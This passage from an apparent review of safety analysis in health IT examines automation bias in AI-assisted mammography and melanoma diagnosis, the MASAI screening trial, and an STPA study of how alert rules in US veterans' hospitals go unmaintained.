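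With the tool, the 44 less skilled readers gained 1.6 percentage points of sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most skilled readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 harder ones (3.4 to 25.7). The tool had marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the harder ones, so the skilled readers' losses were mostly on cancers it had not marked.

One explanation is that skilled readers had more correct decisions to lose. A reader who would have missed a cancer anyway cannot be misled into missing it, and the six best readers had unaided sensitivity of 40% on the harder cancers, against 29% for the others. But the loss amounts to only about 13 decisions, and the researchers drew the boundary between the groups after looking at the results. They also chose the best readers by their unaided scores, so some of those readers had probably done unusually well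 in that session and would have scored lower in another session even without the tool. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence because a reader's skill score was not significantly correlated with sensitivity, but the correlation fell only just short of significance. Their finding is a good reason to look beyond averages, but it is weaker evidence that prompts generally harm the best readers.

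Experience seemed to give some protection in a later experiment with more explicit advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study.

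| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well with correct advice. With wrong advice, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones, but still got most ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a rating. That is an error of commission, whereas most of the harm in the prompt experiments came from omissions. The difference may arise because a prompt marks an area for the reader to inspect and accept or reject, while a suggested rating gives the reader a conclusion.

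The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can be swayed by wrong advice, but these percentages do not measure how much harm AI does in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that the system was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than software in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences. The radiologists also did not rate the same mammograms without advice, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so some of the errors might have occurred anyway.

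Human advice may cause the same problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. This matters for the comparison with ordinary screening, because in many programmes two people read each mammogram, and the second may know what the first decided.

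### Results from real screening

The largest body of randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. It compared standard reading by two radiologists with AI-supported reading. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists saw the marks only after viewing the images without them.

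The trial's early results showed that screening with AI support detected more cancers and reduced the reading workload by about 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final report, addressed the remaining worry that more cancers might appear between screening rounds, after a woman had received an all-clear. Sánchez gives the trial's main figures.

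| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The arrangement with AI found more cancers with about half the work, without giving more healthy women a false alarm. The rate of interval cancers was no worse, within the margin the researchers had set in advance. It may have been lower, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

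AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. In the trial's early results, the AI group also had more in situ cancers (60 versus 38), which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

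Results from routine practice are similar. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which readers with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the readers may have contributed to these results.

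England has begun recruiting for a larger trial, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### How dependent layers can still do better

The trials and the experiments seem to conflict because they measured different things. A trial such as MASAI compares ways of combining readers and software across all the women screened. The experiments on missed cancers look only at cases where the software fails, which are a minority in practice. Software can make readers less accurate in those cases and still improve results overall.

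Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 cancers, 800 easy and 200 hard, the miss rates are the same as before except that the software also changes the reader's behaviour. When it marks a cancer, the reader's miss rate falls from 5% to 2% for easy cancers and from 60% to 25% for hard ones. When it marks nothing, the reader is falsely reassured and misses 10% of easy cancers and 80% of hard ones.

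| Cancers | Number | Missed by the reader alone | Missed by the reader with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the cancer | 840 | 86 | 35 |
| Software misses the cancer | 160 | 74 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 135 |

The reader with software misses 25 fewer cancers overall, although both kinds of dependence are present. The software mostly misses cancers that are hard to detect, and its failure to mark them makes the reader more likely to miss them too. With the software, the reader finds cancers in 51 women that would otherwise have been missed, but misses cancers in 26 women that would otherwise have been found. Alberdi and colleagues warned of such a transfer of risk between groups of patients, which an overall detection rate does not show.

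Whether the software helps or harms overall depends on how often it fails. If the miss rates within each row stay the same, this software does more harm than good once it misses more than about 27% of cancers. The tool missed 67% of the cancers in the 2004 experiment, and the AI missed 35% in the eye-tracking study. Both studies needed many failures to measure their effect, so their overall results would poorly predict results in a clinic. A good result in one screening programme also does not guarantee one in another where the software is less accurate.

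An analyst who draws the reader and the software as two slices of Swiss cheese can show shared difficulty as a common cause of holes in both. It is harder to show that a hole in one slice enlarges the hole in the next. In STAMP, the unmarked film is feedback that changes the reader's process model, so an analyst would have reason to look for this influence. But a control structure contains no miss rates, so the analyst would need measurements to determine whether the 51 outnumber the 26.

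MASAI's design created a further dependence, because one AI error could weaken two defences. If the AI scored a cancer too low, the mammogram was less likely to get a second human reader, and the first reader might also have seen no AI mark on it. The interval-cancer results suggest that this did not outweigh the benefits in Sweden. Radiologists first looked at the images without marks, which may have helped, but the trial did not test that step separately.

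Programmes can also keep the human and AI readings separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so the absence of an AI mark could not reassure them. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement still needs both human readers, whereas MASAI saved almost half of their work.

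Keeping the human and software readings separate does not help find cancers that are hard for both. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used Norwegian screening data to compare two versions of an AI model, the older of which was used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which the human readers had not caught, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% with the older version. Some interval cancers were probably not visible at the time of screening, so no software could find them all. Still, almost all of the improvement was on cancers that people were already finding. In 2005, Alberdi and colleagues had suggested that developers tune their tools towards the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if average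 accuracy did not improve.

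## Computer-aided diagnosis: an STPA of clinician and software

The mammogram experiments measured how readers respond when software is wrong, but they offer developers little guidance on designing the software's interface. STPA is meant to produce requirements for that design. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied it to software that proposes a diagnosis from a medical image. Part of the study uses photographs of moles and of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

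### Losses, hazards and controllers

Hagiwara and colleagues analysed only the interaction between the clinician and the software, excluding poor data, algorithm failures and the imaging equipment. They wanted to prevent four losses: harm to the patient, delayed or incorrect treatment decisions, loss of the clinician's trust in the software, and inaccurate or unreliable diagnoses. They listed five hazards and turned each into a constraint.

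| Hazard | Linked losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The clinician relies too heavily on the software (automation bias) | Patient harm, wrong treatment, lost trust | The clinician must not rely too heavily on it |
| H-2: Algorithm aversion | Patient harm, wrong treatment, inaccurate diagnosis | The clinician must avoid algorithm aversion |
| H-3: The software's explanations are inconsistent or unclear | Wrong treatment, lost trust, inaccurate diagnosis | Explanations must be consistent and clear |
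| H-4: Communication between clinician and software breaks down | All four | Communication must be seamless and clear |
| H-5: The clinician's understanding does not match the output | All four | The clinician's understanding must align with the output |

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject software's advice even when it is good. In the table, H-1 has no link to inaccurate diagnosis, although accepting a wrong output leads directly to one. The constraint for H-5, read literally, would forbid clinicians from disagreeing with a wrong diagnosis. Presumably it means only that they should understand the software's output.

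The control structure has three main parts. The clinician runs the software, asks it for clarification, verifies its output and makes the final diagnosis. The software analyses the patient's data and proposes a diagnosis. An explanation module inside the software gives reasons. The patient, the imaging equipment and the treatment are drawn in dotted lines, as context only. Hagiwara and colleagues derived 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios from five control actions. They traced the scenarios to limits of the algorithm and system resources, gaps in the interface, and the clinician's trust, and gave priority to the last two.

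### Accepting a wrong diagnosis, rejecting a right one

Suppose a patient has a melanoma and the software calls it a harmless mole. The dermatologist agrees without checking the software's reasons or considering another diagnosis, which is unsafe control action 11 (UCA-11) in the study. In the loss scenario, nothing on the screen shows how reliable this output is, so the dermatologist has no prompt to doubt it. The constraint is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the software. Under the resulting guideline, G4, designers should promote "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the software's reliability, and encourage reflection. The interface implements G4 through reminders to verify the output and prompts to think again.

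Now suppose the software correctly identifies the melanoma, but the dermatologist disregards the finding (UCA-12). This could happen through one of the study's loss scenarios, in which the software's explanation is technically correct but does not fit how the clinician thinks about the problem. For example, the software might highlight the skin at the edge of the lesion when the dermatologist expects it to highlight the pigment inside. The dermatologist concludes that the software is wrong and sends the patient home. The constraint is to avoid algorithm aversion, and the guideline is again G4.

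Both errors lead to the same guideline, which is a problem. A reminder to check before accepting may help the first patient, but in the second case it could make a sceptical dermatologist even less willing to accept the software's output. The interface would need some sign of whether the output is right to determine whether to encourage caution or acceptance. The other guidelines offer a few possible signs.

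| Guideline | What the interface provides |
|---|---|
| G1: Make explanations clear | Structured panels, simplified images, a written summary |
| G2: Show the system's status and reliability | Progress indicators, a confidence score |
| G3: Let clinicians ask for more explanation | Buttons and interactive queries |
| G4: Promote calibrated trust and reflection | Reflection prompts, reminders to verify |
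| G5: Keep different explanations coherent and show conflicts | An agreement score |
| G6: Limit mental workload | A clean layout, details on request, patient information |

Hagiwara and colleagues built a working prototype with these features. A large language model summarizes the explanations and suggests next steps. The confidence score gives the software's certainty about its diagnosis, and the agreement score measures how closely several explanation methods match. The researchers concede that clinicians might read the summary and skip the explanations beneath it, which would be a new form of automation bias, and that showing two scores might add to their workload. No clinicians took part in the evaluation, but user studies are planned.

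Experiments elsewhere suggest that explanations do more to keep people from rejecting correct AI advice than from accepting incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. They overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations can still improve overall accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judging 16 images had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that gave explanations than with one that did not.

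Reassuring explanations seem to increase the risk of over-reliance. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of these also reported over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time. Explaining why the software is uncertain might work better. In a user study with medical experts, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) found that such explanations improved calibrated trust more than an uncertainty score alone. This supports the idea behind the agreement score, provided that the score identifies cases that deserve doubt.

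### Agreement between explanations as a warning

Hagiwara and colleagues tested the agreement score on 40 images of moles and melanomas from the public PH2 collection, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They hypothesized that when independent explanation methods disagree, the model's reasoning is uncertain or ambiguous, and a clinician should look more closely.

They compared two pairs of methods. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients both produce heatmaps of the parts of the image that influenced the output. The researchers reduced each heatmap to a marked area and calculated the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area both methods mark divided by the area at least one marks. IoU is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that do not overlap. In this study, TCAV and SHAP rated the importance of concepts that a person could recognise, such as a pattern of pigment. The researchers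 compared the two sets of ratings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the ratings are in the same proportions.

| Methods compared | Measure | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and integrated gradients | IoU | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| TCAV and SHAP | Cosine similarity | 0.70 | 0.15 |

They counted a score of 0.5 or more as high agreement and 0.4 or less as low. With a mean of 0.13 and such a small variance, at least four in five images must have had low heatmap agreement, and probably nearly all did. In their example of how the warning would work, the software labels an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma with high confidence, and the low heatmap agreement of 0.363 is supposed to prompt the clinician to review the case. But 0.363 is almost three times the average. A clinician who saw the warning on nearly every image would soon ignore it, as the nurses did with false sepsis alerts.

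An IoU of 0.13 is also weak evidence about whether the methods disagree, because methods that agree about the location and methods that are unrelated can both score near that value. According to the review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions, while integrated gradients works pixel by pixel. Suppose Grad-CAM marks 30% of an image and integrated gradients marks 5%, all of it inside the Grad-CAM area. The methods agree about the location, but their IoU is only 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. Two methods that each marked a random quarter of the image would typically score about 0.14.

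A more general reason for caution, given by Elangovan and Ting (2026) in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, is that heatmap methods calculate different things and need not agree. They measured how much the heatmaps of three chest X-ray models changed during the last stage of training. With the LayerCAM method, the InceptionV3 model looked the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 scored higher, at 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. A disagreement between two methods may therefore reflect differences between the methods more than uncertainty in the model.

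Hagiwara and colleagues do not report whether the software was wrong more often when agreement was low, which is the most important gap in the test. They inspected low-agreement images and found that many had ambiguous or complex patterns, which is suggestive. But to support their conclusion that disagreement is "not merely a methodological artifact", they would need a comparison with the correct diagnoses. They acknowledge that several methods can agree while reflecting the same error, and that disagreement does not prove a diagnosis wrong.

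*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, 2026) found that diagnostic software was correct more often when its heatmaps fell on the parasite. The software's answers were correct 73.8% of the time when none of three explanation methods supported them and 89.5% when all three did. A method counted as supporting an answer only if its heatmap sufficiently overlapped the area that annotators had already marked as the parasite. A clinic would have no such marking for a new patient. The study therefore does not supply the missing comparison, because it does not show that agreement among heatmaps goes with correct answers.

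A related signal was of little value in a much larger test. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined 303,768 decisions by each of two models on chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data and from hospitals in California and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based mainly on the model's confidence. The detector's AUC never rose by more than 0.011. For one model, a concentrated heatmap was a slight sign of error at the training hospital but a sign of a correct answer in Vietnam, so adding the measure made the detector worse in Vietnam. Chapagai and colleagues did not test disagreement between methods and note that it might behave differently.

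Confidence did only modestly better. Keeping the more confident half of the positive findings lowered the share of false ones at every site, by 6 to 14 percentage points. The confidence score therefore has better support than the prototype's other score. But confidence fails in cases like the mole that the software confidently calls melanoma, so it was reasonable to look for another signal.

### Is over-reliance a hazard or a cause?

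The handbook by Leveson and Thomas lists "operator is distracted" among the causes that beginners mistake for hazards. "Clinician relies too heavily" looks like the same mistake, since it describes one component instead of the whole system and explains how a misdiagnosis might happen. The handbook also advises against using "unsafe" in a hazard because the word hides the condition that makes the system unsafe. "Too heavily" has the same fault, because it means little more than "more heavily than is safe".

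Two hazards closer to the handbook's definition would be "a patient with melanoma has no biopsy or follow-up arranged" and "a patient with a harmless mole is due to have surgery". Over-reliance would then appear in the last step of the analysis, as one explanation of why a dermatologist failed to order a biopsy.

Hagiwara and colleagues present automation bias as a hazard their analysis identified, but they put it into the analysis at the first step. Their list of five hazards also leaves out some routes to harm. A dermatologist might examine a melanoma carefully and judge it harmless, and the software might independently make the same mistake. The dermatologist has neither relied on the software nor rejected it, and the explanation may be clear. The patient is harmed although none of the five hazards is present. The overlap between readers' and software's misses in the British trial showed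 that such cases are not rare, at least in breast screening.

Hagiwara and colleagues could answer that the system they analysed is the interaction, that reliance is a state of it, and that a wrong output is the worst-case condition in which reliance leads to harm. This fits the wording of the handbook's definition, and the handbook lets analysts choose the system's boundary. But it recommends including the parts designers can control, and a developer has more control over its model than over how much a dermatologist relies on it. A better answer is that the mistake may have done little damage to the design, because an analysis that began with the missing biopsy could also have led to a reminder to verify.

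The constraint "must not rely too heavily" is harder to defend. It is the inverse of a hazard, as STPA requires, but a designer cannot measure or enforce it because it sets no acceptable level of reliance. That level depends on how often the software is wrong for patients like this one. The constraint also makes the clinician responsible for avoiding a bias that the screen may encourage. Hagiwara and colleagues could reply that their guidelines and prototype supply the detail, but even if a developer built a reminder, nobody could tell whether it had reduced reliance enough.

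More usable constraints are possible. The software could withhold its diagnosis until the dermatologist has recorded one, much as radiologists in the MASAI trial looked at the images before they saw the AI's marks. A developer could also set a target, such as requiring that when the software is wrong, dermatologists still correctly diagnose at least 95% of the lesions they get right on their own. The figure is arbitrary, but a test could show whether a design meets it.

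### The model's errors outside the boundary

A clinician can endanger a patient by accepting a wrong diagnosis from the software or by rejecting a correct one. Which patients the software misdiagnoses, and why, depends largely on the data and the algorithm, which Hagiwara and colleagues excluded. Their list of unsafe control actions does include misleading output from the software (UCA-2), and they name limits of the algorithm as one source of loss scenarios, but they don't trace these causes back to training data, thresholds or a change of hospital.

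An analysis confined to the interaction between clinician and software can miss problems like the one in Chapagai and colleagues' results. At the training hospital, one of their models detected 42% of cases of edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs. In California, with the same threshold, it detected less than 1% (about one of 121). It still ranked patients reasonably well, so the main fault was the threshold. A radiologist who trusted this model's negative results would be relying on it too heavily, but a prompt to reflect would be a poor remedy. The hospital in California needed to reset the threshold using its own patients, and in such an analysis, nobody is responsible for doing that.

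The boundary also weakens the idea of calibrated trust. Dermatologists can learn how far to trust the software only if they find out when it was wrong, for instance from biopsy results. Because the control structure includes the patient and treatment only as context, the analysis gives little reason to check whether those results ever reach the dermatologist or the developer. The narrow scope kept the analysis manageable, and Hagiwara and colleagues say that factors outside it remain important and refer readers to other frameworks for them.

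### The comparison with other safety methods

Hagiwara and colleagues chose STPA because they thought existing methods did too little to account for how clinicians interpret and act on AI output. They rated four approaches by how explicitly each models the interaction between people and AI.

| Approach | What it mainly does | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Supports an argument that a learned model has properties such as robustness | Minimal |
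| HAZOP and its variant SHARD | Finds hazards by applying guidewords to a system's operation | Moderate |
| SMART | Structures the analysis of clinical risks from health software | Moderate |
| STPA | Models control, feedback and unsafe interactions | Explicit |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, using a single criterion that favours STPA. They did not apply the other methods to the same diagnostic system, so the table cannot show that STPA finds more hazards. STPA may differ less from HAZOP than the ratings suggest, because its four types of unsafe control action also work as guidewords. An analyst using HAZOP could apply "not done" or "too late" to the clinician's check and find the same omission.

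AMLAS gets the lowest rating because it focuses on the learned model, which Hagiwara and colleagues left out. A developer could use it to examine how the model performs on different patients, then use those results in an STPA to decide when the screen should show a diagnosis.

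## Alert rules in US veterans' hospitals: an STPA of the organisation behind the software

Hagiwara and colleagues left out the people who maintain diagnostic software once a hospital is using it. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) focused on those people in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*. The four MIT researchers, including Leveson, carried out an STPA of the alerts that clinicians see at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system. They looked only at sites that use Oracle's Millennium, the commercial record system that is replacing the VA's own.

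These alerts come from written rules whose logic an engineer can read, not from models trained on past patients. A typical rule warns a doctor who orders a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes. The findings about upkeep still matter for learned models, because both kinds of software depend on things that other people change, such as drug codes, data fields and clinical guidelines. If a laboratory renames a test, a rule may stop working and a sepsis model may treat the result as missing. Somebody has to notice in either case, which is probably harder with a learned model because its performance can decline gradually and it has no line of logic that an engineer can check.

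### Who controls the rules

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor (Oracle) | Releases standard rules and updates | Requests for information from the health IT team |
| Clinical council | Approves requests for rules | Clinicians' requests and near misses; the IT team's view of what is feasible |
| Health IT team | Adds, changes and removes rules | Clinicians' fault reports, technical statistics, counts of ignored alerts |
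| Alert software | Shows alerts, blocks orders, starts follow-up tasks | Patient data, clinicians' entries and overrides |
| Clinicians | Order tests and treatment | The patient, the record, alerts |

A clinician who wants a new rule asks the clinical council, a group of clinicians from one specialty. If the council agrees, the health IT team checks that the rule is technically feasible, then writes, tests and installs it. The vendor separately supplies about a third of the rules ready-made. This analysis treats the software as a controller, which is clearly right where the software can block an order.

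The list of losses includes staff burnout as well as harm to patients. A flood of useless alerts is therefore a problem even if no patient is harmed.

### A broken rule that nobody reports

One unsafe control action is that the health IT team doesn't fix a broken rule. In the scenario behind it, the team doesn't know about the fault, because it learns of faults mainly when a clinician chooses to submit a report, called a ticket. In a later presentation of the study, *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2026) quote an interviewee who said, "if nobody submits a ticket, we just don't know that".

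*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a real failure of this kind at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients would not have triggered an alert during their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore stayed normal for a year and then fell slowly. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. By then the software had missed an estimated 9,774 alerts.

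Kim (2025), in *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, analyses the same fault, a rule that nobody updates after a drug code changes. She suggests that when no alert appears, the IT team may assume that the rule is working. The nurse in the sepsis example made the same mistake by taking a blank screen to mean that the patient was fine.

Tickets are much better at revealing unwanted alerts than missing ones. When a software upgrade at the Boston hospital produced about 1.24 million alerts instead of the expected 380,000, many users complained immediately. But an alert for lead testing in two-year-olds failed for 850 days because someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident. Wright and colleagues found this only by plotting how often each of 201 alerts had appeared over several years.

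The VA's IT team would struggle to do the same. It has a simple log of the alerts that appeared, but it keeps the detailed records for only 30 days, and nobody tracks trends over months or years. Keeping weekly counts for every rule would be an easy way to catch some silent failures, though a slow decline like the amiodarone one could still go unnoticed.

### An update that never arrives

Another unsafe control action is that the IT team does not install a vendor's rule when a new version is available. In one scenario that Thomas and colleagues describe, the team doesn't know about the new version. It acts only when the vendor notifies it, and nothing ensures that the vendor will. As a result, the VA is several versions behind on some rules.

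In a different scenario, the team knows about the update but declines it because the accompanying software might break the VA's existing rules. The team cannot adapt the vendor's rule to a particular hospital, so it often writes extra rules to fill the gaps. These make the collection larger and harder to maintain, and the vendor's next update may break them. The vendor may never hear about the damage. Declining an update can therefore be sensible for the team, even though it leaves an outdated rule in use. Better notification would solve the problem in the first scenario but not in this one.

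### A doctor orders two drugs that interact

A clinician may also give a treatment known to interact badly with something else about the patient. In one scenario, a doctor orders two incompatible drugs in the same session. The software checks each new drug only against drugs already in the record, so no alert appears. A pharmacist might notice, unless the patient collects the drugs from different pharmacies.

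In another scenario, the alert appears, but the doctor dismisses it. Warnings about serious dangers can look the same as trivial ones, and the doctor habitually closes them all to get through the day's work. The VA has about 70% more rules than civilian users of the system, which may strengthen the habit.

Suppose a patient is harmed and a reviewer examines only this one order. If no alert appeared, the reviewer may conclude that the doctor should have known about the interaction. If an alert did appear, the reviewer will see that the doctor overrode it. Either way, the obvious remedy is a reminder to take more care. The reviewer would miss the gap in the software's comparison, which puts other patients at risk, and the many useless alerts about other patients that led the doctor to dismiss this one. They would also miss that nobody was responsible for checking whether the rule worked.

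A real fault at the VA was even harder for doctors to notice, because an order that wrongly raised no warning would have looked the same as a safe one. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes a coding error that sent wrong drug identifiers from hospitals with the new record system to a database shared with hospitals on the old system. Doctors at hospitals on the old system relied on those identifiers for automatic checks on interactions, allergies and duplicate orders. The wrong identifiers dated back to October 2020, but staff did not discover them until March 2023.

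Oracle had tested whether data reached the database from the new system, but not whether it was accurate when the older sites used it. Investigating the error uncovered more faults in the transfer of drug and allergy data, and the VA Office of Inspector General estimated that about 250,000 patients were affected. The VA could not determine who, if anyone, had been harmed. Even the MIT analysis might have missed this error, because its boundary included the new record system but not the older sites that received the data.

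### Work that belongs to nobody

The scenarios share several causes, and the most basic is staffing, since three or four people manage about 4,000 rules. Spending half a day a year on each rule would take 2,000 working days, or 500 for each of four people, which is about twice as many as a year contains. In practice they deal with tickets and requests, and approved rules can wait for weeks behind federal mandates and security repairs.

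No rule has a formal clinical owner once it is live. Nobody systematically checks whether a change in medical guidelines has made a rule obsolete, or whether the rule helps patients. Many groups wrongly assume that the IT team does this. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, experienced staff called "super users" voluntarily look after some rules. The VA carefully records why it approved each rule, which Thomas and colleagues consider a strength that many other organisations lack. But that record isn't linked to the live rule, so a later editor can't easily find out what the rule was for.

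An owner would also have to settle conflicts between specialties. One rule automatically updates the weight used to calculate drug doses whenever staff weigh the patient. Hospital wards value it because their doctors often forget to enter the weight. Cancer specialists need a fixed weight for a course of chemotherapy, but the rule can change it after a routine visit to a family doctor, so they have to review the treatment plan by hand. The rule works as its designers intended, but a design that is safe on the wards creates a hazard in cancer care.

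Nobody is responsible for monitoring the existing data on the rules' performance. The software produced 10 million alerts in 30 days, and the two available estimates of the share of alerts that clinicians overrode are 85.1% and 92%. A handful of rules account for many of the overrides behind the 85.1% estimate, and several of those rules concern business processes more than clinical care. Fixing them might bring quick relief, but nobody is responsible for doing so.

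Thomas and colleagues go too far when they treat these percentages as the share of alerts that are false or need no action. They acknowledge that the 92% includes messages whose only button is "OK", which count as overridden when a clinician has only read them. Clinicians also dismiss correct alerts, as readers in the British mammography trial dismissed correct prompts. The true share of useless alerts could be well below 85%, but nobody at the VA has worked it out.

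The IT team told the researchers that it had never received findings from the VA's root cause analyses, its formal investigations of harm to patients. A companion report, *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)* (Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), adds that nobody could remember such an investigation ever identifying a flaw in the alert software. The report attributes this partly to the VA's guide for investigators, which relies on simple cause-and-effect diagrams and single chains of events.

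### The recommendations

Thomas and colleagues recommend that the VA should:

- give rules a formal owner, who monitors guidelines, effectiveness and side effects, and whose role survives staff turnover and reorganisation;
- look for faults before patients meet them, through hazard analysis, studies of how people use the software, and tools that flag a rule when a guideline or drug code changes;
- agree a simple, documented process by which the vendor announces every update;
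- employ enough people to monitor existing rules as well as answer tickets;
- make accident investigators check whether a rule contributed to the harm or could have prevented it.

The proposals follow closely from the scenarios, but the ownership proposal depends on the staffing proposal, because an owner without time to examine the rules would change little. Thomas and colleagues do not estimate how many people the work needs. Leveson and colleagues argue that most activities in a good safety programme cost little, because the VA can move staff from work that does not directly reduce harm, but they do not say which work that is.

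The 2026 presentation gives more detailed advice. Whoever creates a rule should state in advance how it should improve patients' health, so that an owner can later check whether it did. Alerts should offer "Accept" and "Ignore" instead of "OK", and the software should ask clinicians why they ignored an alert. At the current rate, asking every time would mean more than eight million questions a month and add to the burnout the analysis was meant to prevent, so it would be wiser to ask about a small sample of alerts.

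### What Reason's model would also have found

An analyst using the Swiss cheese model could have found many of these problems and classed them as latent conditions. Reason's examples include understaffing and alarms that nobody trusts. The 30-day logs, the missing owner and the lack of a hazard analysis would count too. HFACS has categories for most of them under supervision and the organisation, although classifying the vendor's part would require the extended version with "outside factors".

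The weight rule fits the Swiss cheese model less well, because it is a defence for patients on the ward but a hole for patients on chemotherapy. The cycle in which local repairs and vendor updates break each other is also hard to draw as a row of slices. The difference between the two methods is most useful for broken rules that nobody reports. A Swiss cheese diagram can show the broken rule as a hole, but the IT team that should repair it isn't a barrier between the patient and the drug, so an analyst who draws only defences might leave the team out. STPA requires the analyst to ask what the team believes about the rule and what information could correct that belief.

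However, STPA may deserve less credit than this suggests. Thomas and colleagues say that many of their scenarios came from interviews with experts, and people who manage 4,000 rules with three colleagues would probably have mentioned that workload to any investigator who asked.

### The evidence, and what has happened since

The study relies mainly on those interviews, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that its lists of unsafe control actions and scenarios are incomplete. Leveson and colleagues report that the VA's own experts reviewed the results and judged them plausible. Plausibility is a reasonable test for a method that looks for accidents before they happen, but it doesn't show how often a scenario occurs or how many patients it harms. The VA also partly funded the companion report, and Leveson and Thomas developed the method they applied.

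Both MIT reports get at least one supporting figure wrong. They state that 93% of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' computer systems, had experienced an alert software malfunction in the last year. In the survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 of 29 officers had experienced one at some time, and about two-thirds had them at least yearly. The 29 were volunteers from a professional mailing list, not a representative sample.

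In March 2026, Thomas and colleagues still presented the changes as proposals. They do not report that the VA has adopted any of them or that any has reduced harm to patients. The closest they come to reporting a result is saying that tools for searching the rules have "already shown success" with pharmacy teams, but they give no figures.

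## Welfare-fraud detection in the Netherlands

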